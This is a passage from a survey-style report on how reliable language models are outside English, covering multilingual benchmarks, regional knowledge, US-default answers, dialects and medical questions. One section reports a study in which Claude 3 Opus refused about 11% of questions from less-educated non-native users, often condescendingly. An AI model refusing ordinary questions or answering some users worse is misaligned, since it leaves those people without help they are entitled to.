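$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{1 - rA}{1 - A}$$

Anthropic gives only relative scores in the table, so the English scores in this calculation are assumptions:

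| English score | Relative score | Errors per 100 in English | Errors per 100 in Yoruba | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98.5% | 5 | 6.4 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 98.5% | 10 | 11.4 | 1.1 |
| 95% | 87% | 5 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 87% | 10 | 21.7 | 2.2 |

If Fable scores 95% in English, it makes 6.4 errors per hundred questions in Yoruba, compared with 5 in English. If Haiku scores 90% in English, it makes 21.7 errors in Yoruba, compared with 10. When two models have the same Yoruba score relative to English, the one with the higher English score has a higher ratio of Yoruba errors to English errors. At a relative score of 87%, that ratio is 2.2 for a model that scores 90% in English and 3.5 for one that scores 95%.

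Some of the test conditions probably inflate the scores. Anthropic ran the models at the highest level of thinking, which is slow and expensive, and left out questions that a safety filter blocked or that went unanswered. It left out at most 1.7% of the questions for any score, but 1.7% is more than the gap between Fable's English and Yoruba scores. If Fable had failed to answer 1.7% of the Yoruba questions and a user counted each of those as an error, its errors would rise from 6.4 to 8.0 per 100 questions.

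The choice of languages matters more. Apart from English, the full table covers only the 14 languages for which Global-MMLU has professional translations or corrections. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but it leaves out Hausa, Igbo, Amharic, Somali and most of the other languages where a gap would be most likely. Tamil is in neither Global-MMLU nor MMLU-ProX, so the parent in Salem could learn nothing directly from either exam. Multiple-choice exams also only require a model to read a language, so a model that picks the right option in Yoruba may still write Yoruba badly.

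The most comparable figures for other companies' models come from outside researchers and mostly concern slightly older models. The slopes that Bajpai and colleagues calculated for academic questions are close in meaning to relative scores. By that measure, Gemini 3 Flash was well ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, while OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B was about level with Claude. These slopes are averages over all the languages, so the figure for Yoruba or Wolof could be much lower.

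### African languages

AfroBench reaches much further into the languages with little text. Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues (2023), in *AfroBench*, combined 22 datasets that cover 64 African languages and 15 kinds of task, such as translation, summarising news and detecting hate speech. They later updated the results with models from 2024. For a direct comparison with English they used a smaller version with seven tasks and 14 African languages:

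| Model | English | African languages, average | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 66.0 | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.6 | 62.8 | 76% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 80.6 | 43.5 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.0 | 39.9 | 50% |

The two open-weight models, Gemma and Llama, were almost as good as the others in English but scored little more than half as high in African languages as they did in English. The size of the gap also depended on the task. GPT-4o sorted texts by topic almost as well in African languages as in English (83.0 compared with 89.2), but its score in school mathematics fell from 88.8 in English to 57.3 in African languages. The mathematics gap has probably shrunk a good deal since, given how well the strongest models of 2026 solve word problems in Swahili and Telugu.

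Models scored higher in languages with more text on the web. Among the African languages, Swahili ranked first and Wolof last. The collection that Ojo and colleagues used to measure this contains more than 2.4 gigabytes of Swahili and 5 megabytes of Wolof. Where training data for a task existed, small models trained only for that task beat the large general ones by about 11.5 points on average. A company that only needs to sort Hausa messages by topic may therefore gain more from a few thousand labelled examples than from a stronger chatbot.

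The figure of 64 languages overstates the coverage, because 60% of them appear in fewer than five of the datasets. For many of these languages, the only evidence is a translation test and a topic test.

Newer results are available for Sahara, a collection of African-language tests introduced in *Where Are We?* (2025). On the leaderboard kept by UBC NLP, Gemini 3 Pro has the highest overall score, 55.7, followed by GPT-5 (50.0), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (37.1) and the open-weight Llama 4 Scout (29.2). Newer versions of a model did not always score higher. GPT-5.1 (48.3) scored slightly below GPT-5, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored below Claude Sonnet 4 (40.8). These scores are averages over several kinds of task, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's table, which gives percentages of an English score. They do show that leading models from late 2025 still differed widely in African languages.

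### Harder mathematics

School mathematics problems are now too easy to distinguish the best models from one another. *PluraMath* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026), released in July 2026, includes problems up to olympiad level. It extends an existing test of 500 problems to 18 more languages, from Hindi and Turkish to Chuvash and Lower Sorbian, which has about 7,000 native speakers. Native speakers, most with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science, checked every problem.

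The team tested 27 models on the problems. The score weights the four levels of difficulty 1, 2, 4 and 8, so the hardest 125 problems account for more than half of it. On average, scores in the new languages were 2.15 points lower than in four high-resource ones. The gap was 0.67 points for Greek and Polish but 4.86 for Chuvash and Amharic.

Those gaps look small largely because all the scores were low. GPT-5.4 averaged 16.2 in the high-resource languages and 15.7 in the new ones, a relative score of 97%. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 6.3 and 6.1. These scores are very low for such strong models, probably because answers were limited to about 2,000 tokens, which is too short for most olympiad problems. Answers also had to appear in a marked box, and Gemini put them there only about a quarter of the time. Hämmerl and colleagues found that models with good scores also tended to follow instructions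 well, and that the strongest models reached their answers in fewer tokens, so the test partly measures whether a model can be brief.

The token limit may also affect some languages more than others. Amharic and Odia need more tokens for the same content, so a model that reasons in Amharic reaches the limit sooner. Many models switched to English while reasoning, which would reduce this effect. Telling the models to reason in English, or first translating the problem back into a high-resource language, brought little improvement.

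### Programming tasks from ten languages

The tasks in Multilingual Terminal-Bench require an AI agent to write a working program. The benchmark comes from LILT, a translation company that also sells what its *Benchmarks Blog* calls "multilingual AI data services". LILT therefore profits if developers believe their models do badly outside English, though the design is careful and the company has published sample tasks.

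*Terminal-Bench-LILT*, by Kim, Uhlig and colleagues, describes the original 300 tasks, 30 in each of ten languages. Native-speaking programmers wrote nearly all of them from problems they had encountered at work. In one German task, the agent has to assign the correct value-added tax rate to each product in a wholesale catalogue. Many product names are long compound words in which the last part determines the rate but the first part is misleading, so a keyword search gets them wrong. The instructions don't explain this because a German programmer would know it.

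GPT-5.5 passed 63.1% of its attempts, Gemini 3.5 Flash 61.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 60.2%. On a later version with 324 tasks, LILT's *The Frontier of Multilingual LLM Performance* reports 73.7% for Claude Opus 5, 67.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 64.5% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 51.5% for a compressed form of the open-weight GLM 5.3 Flash.

When Kim, Uhlig and colleagues gave the top three models English instructions for the German, Hindi and Chinese tasks, pass rates changed by less than 7 points, so the language of the instructions was hardly the problem. The models understood the requests in all of these languages but lacked, or did not apply, the local knowledge the tasks required. This would also explain why German, despite the huge amount of text available in it, had pass rates of only 50% to 57% in the first version, about the same as Hindi.

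But the tasks differ by language, so the German ones may simply be harder. LILT also chose task writers for their ability to design tasks that models find difficult, and accepted fewer than one in ten candidates. A failure rate of over a third on such tasks is weak evidence of how often an agent fails at ordinary work in Germany or India. There is also no English version with equivalent local problems, even though English-speaking programmers have their own unwritten conventions.

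### Languages that beat English

If reliability simply followed the amount of training text, English would come first in every test. It often doesn't.

Kim, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *One ruler to measure them all*, tested how well six models find information in long documents. Their benchmark, ONERULER, covers 26 languages. In its main tasks, the researchers hid one or more sentences containing a number in the text of a book and asked the model for the number. The model could also answer that there was none. In documents of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, the models were most accurate in Polish, at 88%. English ranked sixth, at 83.9%, and Chinese was fourth from the bottom, at 62.1%.

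The Polish result has received more attention than it deserves. The test used a different book for each language, so the sentence may just have been easier to find in the Polish book. One model also accounts for much of the difference. At 128,000 tokens, OpenAI's o3-mini-high, which was especially prone to answering that the number did not exist, scored 92% in Polish and 67% in English. Averaged over six models, that 25-point gap adds about 4 points to Polish's lead over English, which is roughly the entire lead at these lengths.

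Kim, Russell and colleagues found that the gap in model performance between the five languages with the largest Wikipedias and the five with the smallest grew from 11 points in documents of 8,000 tokens to 34 points at 128,000. Tests with short questions, such as Global-MMLU, cannot reveal this. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the numbers are probably out of date. The researchers suspect that developers use too little text from smaller languages when they train models to handle long documents. A newer model trained the same way could well have the same weakness.

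A study from February 2026 found a similar pattern in very short texts. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, used 40 scenarios such as "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", followed by a yes-or-no question: did Mary deceive Lucy? Linguists adapted them from English into 11 other languages. Three models answered each question in one word, as did 480 native speakers, 40 for each language. These are the estimated percentages of correct answers for nine of the 12 languages:

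| Language | People | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| Italian | 94 | 89 | 91 | 93 |
| Catalan | 94 | 92 | 87 | 77 |
| English | 94 | 82 | 91 | 75 |
| German | 94 | 87 | 82 | 88 |
| Turkish | 96 | 78 | 85 | 88 |
| Chinese | 97 | 89 | 86 | 73 |
| Greek | 94 | 72 | 66 | 63 |
| Japanese | 98 | 59 | 59 | 51 |

People did better than the models in every language, although the difference was not statistically significant in two of the 36 comparisons (GPT-4o in Spanish and DeepSeek-V3 in Italian). English ranked sixth among the languages for GPT-4o and eighth for DeepSeek-V3. Grok-3's results did not differ significantly among its five best languages, which included English. In Japanese, DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as random guessing.

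Data volume alone does not easily explain these results. GPT-4o was 10 points more accurate in Catalan than in English, although Catalan has a tiny fraction of the text that English has. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese company's model, did worse in Chinese than in Turkish. The Spanish scenarios were apparently no easier than the English ones, since people did equally well in both languages.

The results for Wolof show that the amount of text matters when there is very little of it. Among languages with plenty of text, the effect of having more seems to level off, and other factors then determine how they rank. Catalan probably benefits from its similarity to Spanish, Italian and French, just as related languages with a common script helped each other in the *ATLAS* experiments. Moskvina and colleagues also suggest that tokenisers suit some languages better than others.

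Their statistical analysis adds less than it seems to. They found that accuracy was higher in languages closer to Spanish, but they chose Spanish as the reference point because the models did best in it. With only 12 languages, the closeness of Italian and Catalan to Spanish could account for most of that pattern. They also measured a language's size by its number of speakers, so they never directly tested the effect of text volume.

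The scenarios test a narrow skill, and the models had to answer in one word without reasoning first. All three models were old when the study appeared. A current model that reasons before answering would probably solve nearly all of these puzzles in English. A useful follow-up would test whether it could also do so in Greek and Japanese.

### Translation errors

A mistranslated question can make a model look worse than it is. LILT found this with GAIA, which tests how well agents search for information and use tools. An earlier multilingual version had relied on machine translation. After bilingual reviewers corrected and adapted the tasks, three models scored 20.7 points higher on average across five languages. Much of the apparent gap between English and these languages had come from the test. An effect of this size is hard to dismiss, although LILT sells this kind of review and some of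 the rise may come from the cultural adaptation rather than from corrected errors.

Machine-translated drafts of benchmarks vary widely in quality between languages. DeepL drafted the Ukrainian, Greek, Kazakh and Uzbek versions of PluraMath, each with 500 problems. Reviewers had to revise 14 of the Ukrainian problems, 27 of the Greek ones and all of the Kazakh and Uzbek ones. Translation errors tend to be worst in the languages where models are already weakest, so an unchecked benchmark will exaggerate the performance gap for those languages. Hämmerl and colleagues also found translation errors in the existing versions of the test they were extending, and some wrong answers in the English version.

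Machine translation can also make a test too easy. Sentences that follow English word order may be easier for a model than natural ones, and a model may favour text that it or a similar model wrote. Singh and colleagues chose Google Translate over a chatbot for this reason. The risk is greater in MMLU-ProX, because a language model produced all the translations and GPT-4.1, one of the models tested, checked most of them.

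Even rare translation errors in the test now matter for the strongest models. If faulty translation made 1% of the Yoruba questions unanswerable, a model that was perfect in English could not score above 99% in Yoruba. Much of Fable's remaining gap of 1.5% could therefore come from errors in the test, and Global-MMLU is close to being unable to measure progress in these languages.

### Leaked questions

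The models' training text may include test questions and their answers. MMLU has been public since 2020, and the test behind PluraMath since 2025. Some of that test's problems also come from textbooks and well-known competitions. Hämmerl and colleagues did not check for leaks, and Ojo and colleagues say they cannot check because developers disclose too little about their training data.

Test questions that leak into training data can distort the gap between languages in either direction. If a model has memorised the English questions but does not recognise them in Yoruba, its English score is too high and the gap looks too wide. If it recognises them in both languages, both scores are too high, and the Yoruba score may be close to 100% of the English score even though the model would do worse on new questions in Yoruba. Stronger models are better at connecting the same content across languages,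 so the second error is probably more likely in frontier models. Nobody outside the companies that develop these models can measure how large that error is.

### Languages without any test

The world has more than 7,000 languages. Global-MMLU covers 42 of them, MMLU-ProX 29 and AfroBench 64. Africa alone has about 2,000 languages with little digital text. *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages* (Hussen, Sewunetie and colleagues, 2026) counted only 41 of these that the models it reviewed support, and only 23 public datasets.

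Models learn from text in far more languages than anyone tests. A model trained on a corpus like FineWeb2 may well produce text that looks like an answer in a language with no benchmark score. The best estimate of its performance there comes from similar languages that have been tested, and the results for Wolof and Chuvash suggest that this estimate should be low. But models can also do better in a language than the amount of text in it would suggest, as they did in Catalan, and only testing can show whether this is true of a given language.

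## Regional knowledge and varieties of a language

A chatbot can misunderstand a Tamil question from a parent in Salem, India, or understand it perfectly and still not know which paracetamol drops Indian pharmacies sell. More Tamil text of any kind would help it understand the language, but it has to learn about Indian medicines from text about India. An Indian parent who asks in English needs that knowledge just as much.

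### Separating the place from the language

A single score mixes these two problems. Researchers can separate them by asking both general questions and questions about a region, each in two languages. Suppose a model answers 80% of general questions correctly in English and 65% in Greek, but 60% of questions about Greece in either language. Asking in Greek lowers the score on general questions by 15 points, so something must make up for that loss when the questions are about Greece.

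Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, applied this design to about 80 models and 13 languages. Their general questions came from the part of Global-MMLU that requires no regional knowledge. The local questions came from regional exams and similar tests, and native speakers kept only those that were about the local culture. Claude Sonnet 4 translated these into English, and native speakers checked the translations.

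Local questions may simply be harder than general ones, so the raw percentages are not comparable. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a formula from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the model's ability θ and the question's difficulty *b*:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

A question has the same difficulty in both languages, while a model has a separate ability for each kind of question in each language. Let Δ be the model's ability in the local language minus its ability in English. Then

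$$\text{knowledge gap} = \Delta_{\text{local questions}} - \Delta_{\text{general questions}}$$

The abilities are in log-odds, which are hard to read directly. This table converts the average results into percentages. It takes a question that a model has an 80% chance of answering correctly in English, and gives its chance in the local language:

| Languages, from least to most digital text | General question | Local question |
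|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | 54% | 75% |
| Bengali, Greek | 61% | 76% |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | 65% | 79% |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | 70% | 83% |

Switching from English to the local language lowers scores a lot on general questions. On local questions the drop is much smaller, and in the last group scores rise. The knowledge gap was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often contain more knowledge about a place than their scores in its language reflect, because weak command of the language lowers those scores.

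Some of the knowledge gap probably comes from translation. The general questions were originally written in English and the local ones in the local language. Anything lost in translation lowers the local-language score on general questions and the English score on local questions, and both widen the gap. Questions that leaked into the training data would also widen it, since they are most likely to appear there in their original language.

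In Chinese, the knowledge gap averaged 1.44 for models from China and 0.74 for the others. Models from the United Arab Emirates had a similar lead in Arabic (1.25 compared with 0.65), though there were only two of them. Translation is a poor explanation for these differences, because all the models answered the same translated questions. A developer's choice of training data evidently affects how much a model knows about a place.

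Adapting an existing model to one language had a less consistent effect. Five models adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic all answered local questions better in that language than in English, but only the Greek and Polish models had a larger knowledge gap than general models. The Persian and Arabic models seem to have gained fluency rather than local knowledge.

Whether a user should ask about local topics in English or in the local language depends on the model. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better in the local language on most sets of local questions. Older results are less favourable to the local language. In *CultureScope* (2025), every model answered questions about Spanish-speaking cultures less accurately in Spanish than in English, even though there is plenty of text in Spanish.

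### Tests written by local people

*BLEnD* by Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024), an early test of everyday knowledge, has about 52,600 question-and-answer pairs on subjects such as food, family and work, covering 16 countries and regions in 13 languages. The questions follow the same templates everywhere, and people from each place supplied the answers. GPT-4, the best model at the time, scored up to 57 points higher for one culture than for another. Models did better in the local language if a fair amount of text was available in it, and otherwise did better in English.

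Exams are another source of local questions. INCLUDE takes its questions from regional academic and professional exams in 44 languages. MILU, a test of knowledge about India, covers ten Indian languages and English. Exam boards wrote such questions to test people, so the questions were not chosen for being hard or easy for models. But they favour the kind of knowledge that schools teach.

The strongest models now do very well on these exams. In September 2026 Anthropic reported MILU results in the *system card* (a developer's report on tests of a model at release) for Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 averaged 93.0%, Opus 5 92.1% and the cheaper Sonnet 5 89.3%. GPT-4o, the best model when MILU came out in 2024, answered fewer than three-quarters of the questions correctly. Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% on Global-MMLU, so there is no sign that it does much worse on Indian content, though the two exams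 may differ in difficulty.

An average over 11 languages can hide a low score in one of them. If Fable 5.1 scored 83% in Odia and averaged 94% in the other ten, its overall average would still be 93.0%. Anthropic's earlier card for Claude Opus 5 also included results for INCLUDE, which the card for Fable 5.1 omits.

Models have more room for improvement on open-ended questions. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes 2,278 questions on ten subjects, from food to law and ethics, in 11 languages and in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The 261 Indian experts who wrote them include a Tamil poet, a Kannada dictionary editor and a chess grandmaster. For each question, they listed what a good answer should contain or avoid and how many points each item is worth. A model then grades the answers against this list.

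OpenAI reported that its models had improved a lot on IndQA but could still improve substantially. A low score is hard to interpret because the company kept only questions that most of its own strongest models had failed. This makes IndQA much harder than a random sample of questions from Indian users, and may put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage against others. The questions also differ between languages, so the scores cannot be used to determine whether a model is better in Tamil than in Bengali.

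The broadest of these tests is *Global PIQA* (2025), which more than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote by hand. Its local part has 100 questions in each of 136 language varieties, and about 60% of the questions refer to local foods, customs or similar things. Each question has two possible answers, and an average native speaker should know which is right. One group spent a month adapting sentences their families and friends had said. Another read its questions aloud to parents and grandparents. The Tamil group tried using language models to draft questions and found the results "consistently inadequate".

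A separate part has 103 four-option multiple-choice questions about everyday physical matters that should not depend on culture, translated into 131 language varieties. Some closed models average over 90% on both parts. The best open-weight model in the comparison, Gemma 4 31B, averages 84.9% on the local questions and 82.4% on the translated ones. On the translated questions, it scores 88.1% in European languages but 60.5% in those of sub-Saharan Africa.

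The two parts are a rough version of the two-by-two design, but guessing earns 50% on one and 25% on the other. If *s* is the score and *c* the score from guessing, the share of questions that a model can really answer is about

$$\frac{s - c}{1 - c}$$

These are the best scores that any model achieved in some of the weakest languages, with the corrected figure in brackets:

| Language | Translated everyday questions | Local questions |
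|---|---|---|
| Lingala | 92% (89%) | 72% (44%) |
| Plateau Malagasy | 95% (93%) | 76% (52%) |
| Isoko | 60% (47%) | 96% (92%) |
| Idoma | 37% (16%) | 75% (50%) |
| Ekpeye | 33% (11%) | 65% (30%) |
| Sundanese | not tested | 70% (40%) |
| Burushaski | not tested | 59% (18%) |

In Lingala and Plateau Malagasy, the best models handle the language well but seem to lack much of the local knowledge. In Ekpeye, a Nigerian language, they mostly fail at the language itself. The raw scores are 65% on local questions and 33% on translated ones, but correcting for guessing reduces the difference from 32 points to 19.

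The scores in individual rows are uncertain. With 100 questions, a score of 72% could easily be 9 points too high or too low, and Lingala and Plateau Malagasy stand out partly because they had the largest drops of all the languages. The local questions also vary in difficulty because different people wrote them, and the Isoko questions may just have been easy.

Frontier models have closed most of the gap on exam questions about India and on everyday questions in most of the languages in *Global PIQA*. In a dozen of the *Global PIQA* languages, however, even the best model still scores below 90% on local questions. One of them is Sundanese, which has tens of millions of speakers in Indonesia.

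### Stereotypes and questions with several right answers

A test of customs can reward stereotypes. If a benchmark asks what people in Spain eat for breakfast and accepts only one answer, a model that assumes every Spaniard eats the same breakfast gets full marks. *Global PIQA* acknowledges that its questions reflect the researchers who wrote them, not whole cultures, and may contain stereotypes.

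This objection is serious for questions about habits, but not for questions about institutions, such as the emergency number or the end of the tax year, which have a definite answer in each country. Habits vary within a country, and test writers have found several ways to allow for this. BLEnD accepts any answer that local people gave. IndQA gives partial credit, although its experts still decide what an ideal answer contains. *Global PIQA* only requires choosing the right one of two options, so a question can have many other good answers.

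None of these methods tests whether a model will apply a typical custom to someone who does not follow it. A model might correctly describe what most families in Tamil Nadu cook for a festival, then suggest that dish to a Tamil user who has just said they don't celebrate the festival. To catch this, a benchmark would need questions from users who don't follow the typical customs, which a model that had learned only the stereotypes would answer badly.

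### The country a model assumes

A model that knows the rules of many countries can still answer wrongly if it picks the wrong country. Users often leave the country out because it is obvious to them. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, tested how models answer such questions. They wrote 44 questions that don't name a place, such as "When does the tax year end?", on subjects including laws, dates and measurements. Annotators translated them into 12 languages and collected the right answers for 49 places where people speak those languages.

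A US answer is sometimes right elsewhere too. For example, the legal drinking age in the dataset is 21 for both the United States and Indonesia. The measure of US bias therefore subtracts the matches that would occur anyway:

$$B_{US} = P_{\text{observed}}(\text{US answer}) - P_{\text{expected}}(\text{US answer})$$

Across 32 models and 11 languages other than English, 50% of responses on average included the US answer, but that answer was also right where people speak the language only 26% of the time. The average bias toward the US answer was therefore 24 points, ranging from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 points for Grok 4.

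The harm is smaller than these figures suggest. In 17.5% of all responses, the model gave the right local answer and added the American one. This was the most common type of response in which the US answer was out of place. When asked in Korean for "my international phone code", one model answered that it depended on the location and listed the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan. This is a reasonable answer to an ambiguous question, though Mor-Lan and colleagues count it as an intrusion. Only 6.5% of responses replaced the local answer with the American one, for instance by giving the date of the US constitution to someone who had asked in French. In another 8.7%, the model chose an answer that is valid in the United States and some other places but not everywhere people speak the language.

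Post-training increased the bias towards US answers. After being trained as assistants, models gave more answers per question, and the added answers often included the US one. Because the lists were longer, models also favoured one country over others that share its language less strongly.

That second kind of bias affects people who share a language with a larger country. In English, models gave the answers for South Africa, New Zealand and Australia less often than their share of the dataset would predict. The same was true of Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador in Spanish, and of Haiti, Congo and Mali in French. Models tended to give the answers for places with larger populations more often (the correlation with the logarithm of population was 0.64), but a tenfold increase in speakers raised a place's index, where 1 means proportional treatment, by only 0.19.

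Naming the country in the question helps, but models still give some American answers. Among models that were over 70% accurate when the question named a place, the more accurate ones gave the US answer in a larger share of their errors. They also made fewer errors, so their users don't necessarily get more American answers.

The language of a question can change which country's rules a model assumes. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven American and Chinese models 60 short prompts about public rules, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", in English and Chinese. When told to give a single answer, the models used US rules in 74.5% of the English responses and Chinese rules in 53.3% of the Chinese ones. All seven models showed the same tendency. A Chinese student in Germany could therefore get Chinese law when asking in Chinese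 and US law when asking in English, instead of German law.

Without the instruction to give one answer, the English responses were often general or compared several countries. The prompts are also noun phrases without context, which probably makes a wrong assumption more likely than in a longer conversation. But the problem occurs in practice. Wang and Suresh cite a report from the 2026 tax season that accountants were correcting AI advice that had applied US tax rules to Canadians.

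The same tendency appears in models' answers to real users' questions. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,077 requests for information that people had sent to chatbots, nearly all in English, and used such requests to evaluate three widely used models. Taking a US perspective by default was one of the four most frequent failures. Letting the models search the web did not consistently improve their answers. In *LUCid* (2026), models also assumed a Western setting in most responses to location-sensitive questions when they had no information about the user.

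A medical test suggests how much the assumed country can matter. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) compares how often a model sent patients to an emergency room before and after the user added one sentence giving a location in the United States:

| Language | No location | US location |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 20.0% | 96.7% |
| Hindi | 0.0% | 73.3% |
| Arabic | 30.0% | 90.0% |
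| Spanish | 13.3% | 70.0% |
| Japanese | 0.0% | 46.7% |
| English | 30.0% | 40.0% |

The advice in English may have changed little because the model already assumed that English speakers were in the United States. But assumed location cannot fully explain the differences between languages, because the figures still range from 40% to 96.7% when users say they are in the United States. The model may take someone who writes in Chinese and gives a US location to be a traveller or recent immigrant, and respond more cautiously. Each figure comes from only 30 responses, but the largest differences are far too big to be due to chance.

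A model could avoid most of these errors by asking where the user is or saying which country its answer applies to. For the parent in Manchester, one sentence saying that the dose applies to American acetaminophen would prevent the mistake.

### Varieties of one language

People in the same country who speak the same language can also get answers of different quality. The ReDial benchmark tests this with reasoning problems that speakers of African American English rewrote in their own variety. Badhe and colleagues report that models often fail on these versions of problems they reliably solve in standard English. The content is the same, so the wording must be responsible. One likely cause is that the training corpus contains less of this variety, partly because word filters remove it more often.

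Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, had native speakers rate ChatGPT's replies to messages in ten varieties of English, including Indian, Nigerian and African American English. The speakers rated replies to varieties other than standard American and British English as more condescending and stereotyped, and as showing poorer comprehension. ChatGPT also tended to use American spelling, even with users from countries where British spelling is normal.

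Arabic speakers talk in regional varieties, but formal texts and exams are mostly in Modern Standard Arabic. In *AL-QASIDA* (2024), Robinson and colleagues found that models understood regional Arabic better than they produced it. The models could write it fairly well but often replied in the standard language instead. A user in Cairo may find such a reply stiff but will usually understand it, so this is a milder failure than misunderstanding the question.

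These studies tested models that are now about two years old. The newest models may well have overcome most of the comprehension problems, as they have with school mathematics in Swahili, but a high score in standard English or Arabic is not evidence that they have.

Many people mix languages within a sentence. Badhe and colleagues report that models often fall back on the dominant language or make grammatical errors where the text switches languages. In *Lost in the Mix* (2025), Mohamed and colleagues found that foreign words in an English text reduced models' comprehension, but English words in a text in another language often improved it.

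Many people write Indian languages in Latin letters on their phones. In research that Badhe and colleagues review, models did consistently worse on such messages than on the same messages in the native script, even when the models seemed to have understood what the user wanted. Users therefore could not assume that a sensible-sounding reply contained equally good advice.

### How users describe themselves

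A model may also change its answers because of what a user says about themselves. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), at MIT, tested this in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. They put a short biography of an invented user before each question and varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin. The questions, about science and common misconceptions, stayed the same.

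GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 were all less accurate for some of these users, especially those with both little education and limited English. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer nearly 11% of questions from less educated users who were not native English speakers, compared with 3.6% of questions asked without a biography. Many of its refusals to less educated users were condescending. Claude 3 Opus also did worse for users from Iran than for equally educated users from the United States.

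All three models are long out of date, and the biographies were much more explicit than what most people tell a chatbot. The closest evidence on current models comes from Ceron and colleagues, who found that poor handling of vulnerable people was another of the four most frequent failures. But they evaluated answers to real requests instead of comparing answers to the same question from different users, so their result does not show whether today's models still give less educated people worse answers.

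## Medicine, law, elections and programming

Persian web text is rich in news but short of clinical notes and contracts. This unevenness between subjects, or *domain skew*, multiplies the skew between languages. The figures in the table are invented, in millions of tokens:

| Language | All text | News | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Language A | 50,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 100 |
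| Language B | 5,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 5 |

English has 200 times as much text as language B overall, 50 times as much news and 2,000 times as much medical text. The medical gap is ten times the overall gap because medicine makes up 2% of the English text but only 0.2% of the text in B. The 10 million tokens of medical text in B would fill about a hundred books, and some of those would be about other countries' drugs and hospitals.

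Knowledge a model learned in English can partly fill gaps in other languages, but it helps more with questions about how the kidney works than with questions about local voting deadlines.

### Medicine

For *Better to Ask in English* (2023), Jin, Chandra and colleagues tested health questions in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, a later study on doses for older patients, reports that the best answers were in English. In the later study's own tests, almost all chatbots scored higher in English than in German.

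*HealMed* (2026) covers more languages and newer models. It has 1,000 medical items in each of nine languages, all taken from existing datasets in English. Of these, 600 have a fixed answer and 400 are open questions. Two medical experts checked and corrected every translation. The table gives averages over 14 models for the fixed answers and ten for the open ones:

| Language | Accuracy compared with English (points) | Open answers scoring below 3 out of 5 |
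|---|---|---|
| English | | 10.3% |
| German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese | −2.1 to −6.5 | 17.4% |
| Thai | −5.9 | 22.8% |
| Swahili | −15.4 | 47.2% |
| Zulu | −28.9 | 59.7% |

The averages combine models with very different results. The five closed models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, answered 79% to 84% of questions correctly in the three smaller languages, only 1.9 to 5.5 points below their scores in the six larger ones. No other model got above 60% in the three smaller languages.

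Three of the weaker models lost 13.6 to 20.8 points despite extra medical training. A model can't use its medical knowledge well in Zulu if its Zulu is poor.

A language model graded the open answers, and the team checked its grades against doctors' grades only in Thai, Chinese and Japanese. Agreement was good in Thai and close to zero in Japanese. Nobody checked the Swahili and Zulu grades, so the last column is much less certain than the accuracy figures.

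The difference in reliability between two widely spoken languages can be very small. In *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 11 public chatbots 150 yes-or-no questions in May 2025. The questions, such as whether cranberries can prevent urinary tract infections, came from a set on health misinformation, and two bilingual clinical experts judged the answers. The chatbots got 4.7% wrong in English and 6.2% in Chinese, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the prompt asked for the view of a committee of experts, the chatbots did very slightly better in Chinese than in English.

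Both tests start from English questions. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) instead collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda (*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*). The workers wrote them in Kinyarwanda (*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*). Experts rated answers to 524 questions on 11 criteria, each out of 5. Gemini 2 averaged 4.49 and GPT-4o averaged 4.48. The models' scores were slightly lower in Kinyarwanda but still above those of local clinicians.

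The clinicians may have lost some points unfairly, because they answered in either English or Kinyarwanda, as they preferred, and a machine translated their answers into the other language. The comparison with clinicians is still useful, because a health worker in a Rwandan village has to choose between the chatbot and whatever other help is available. The chatbot's slightly worse performance than in English may not matter much to that choice.

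AI graders did less well than the chatbots. The best of them matched human experts on only four of the 11 criteria, and *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that the graders performed substantially worse in Kinyarwanda. This is another reason to distrust the open-answer scores in Swahili and Zulu.

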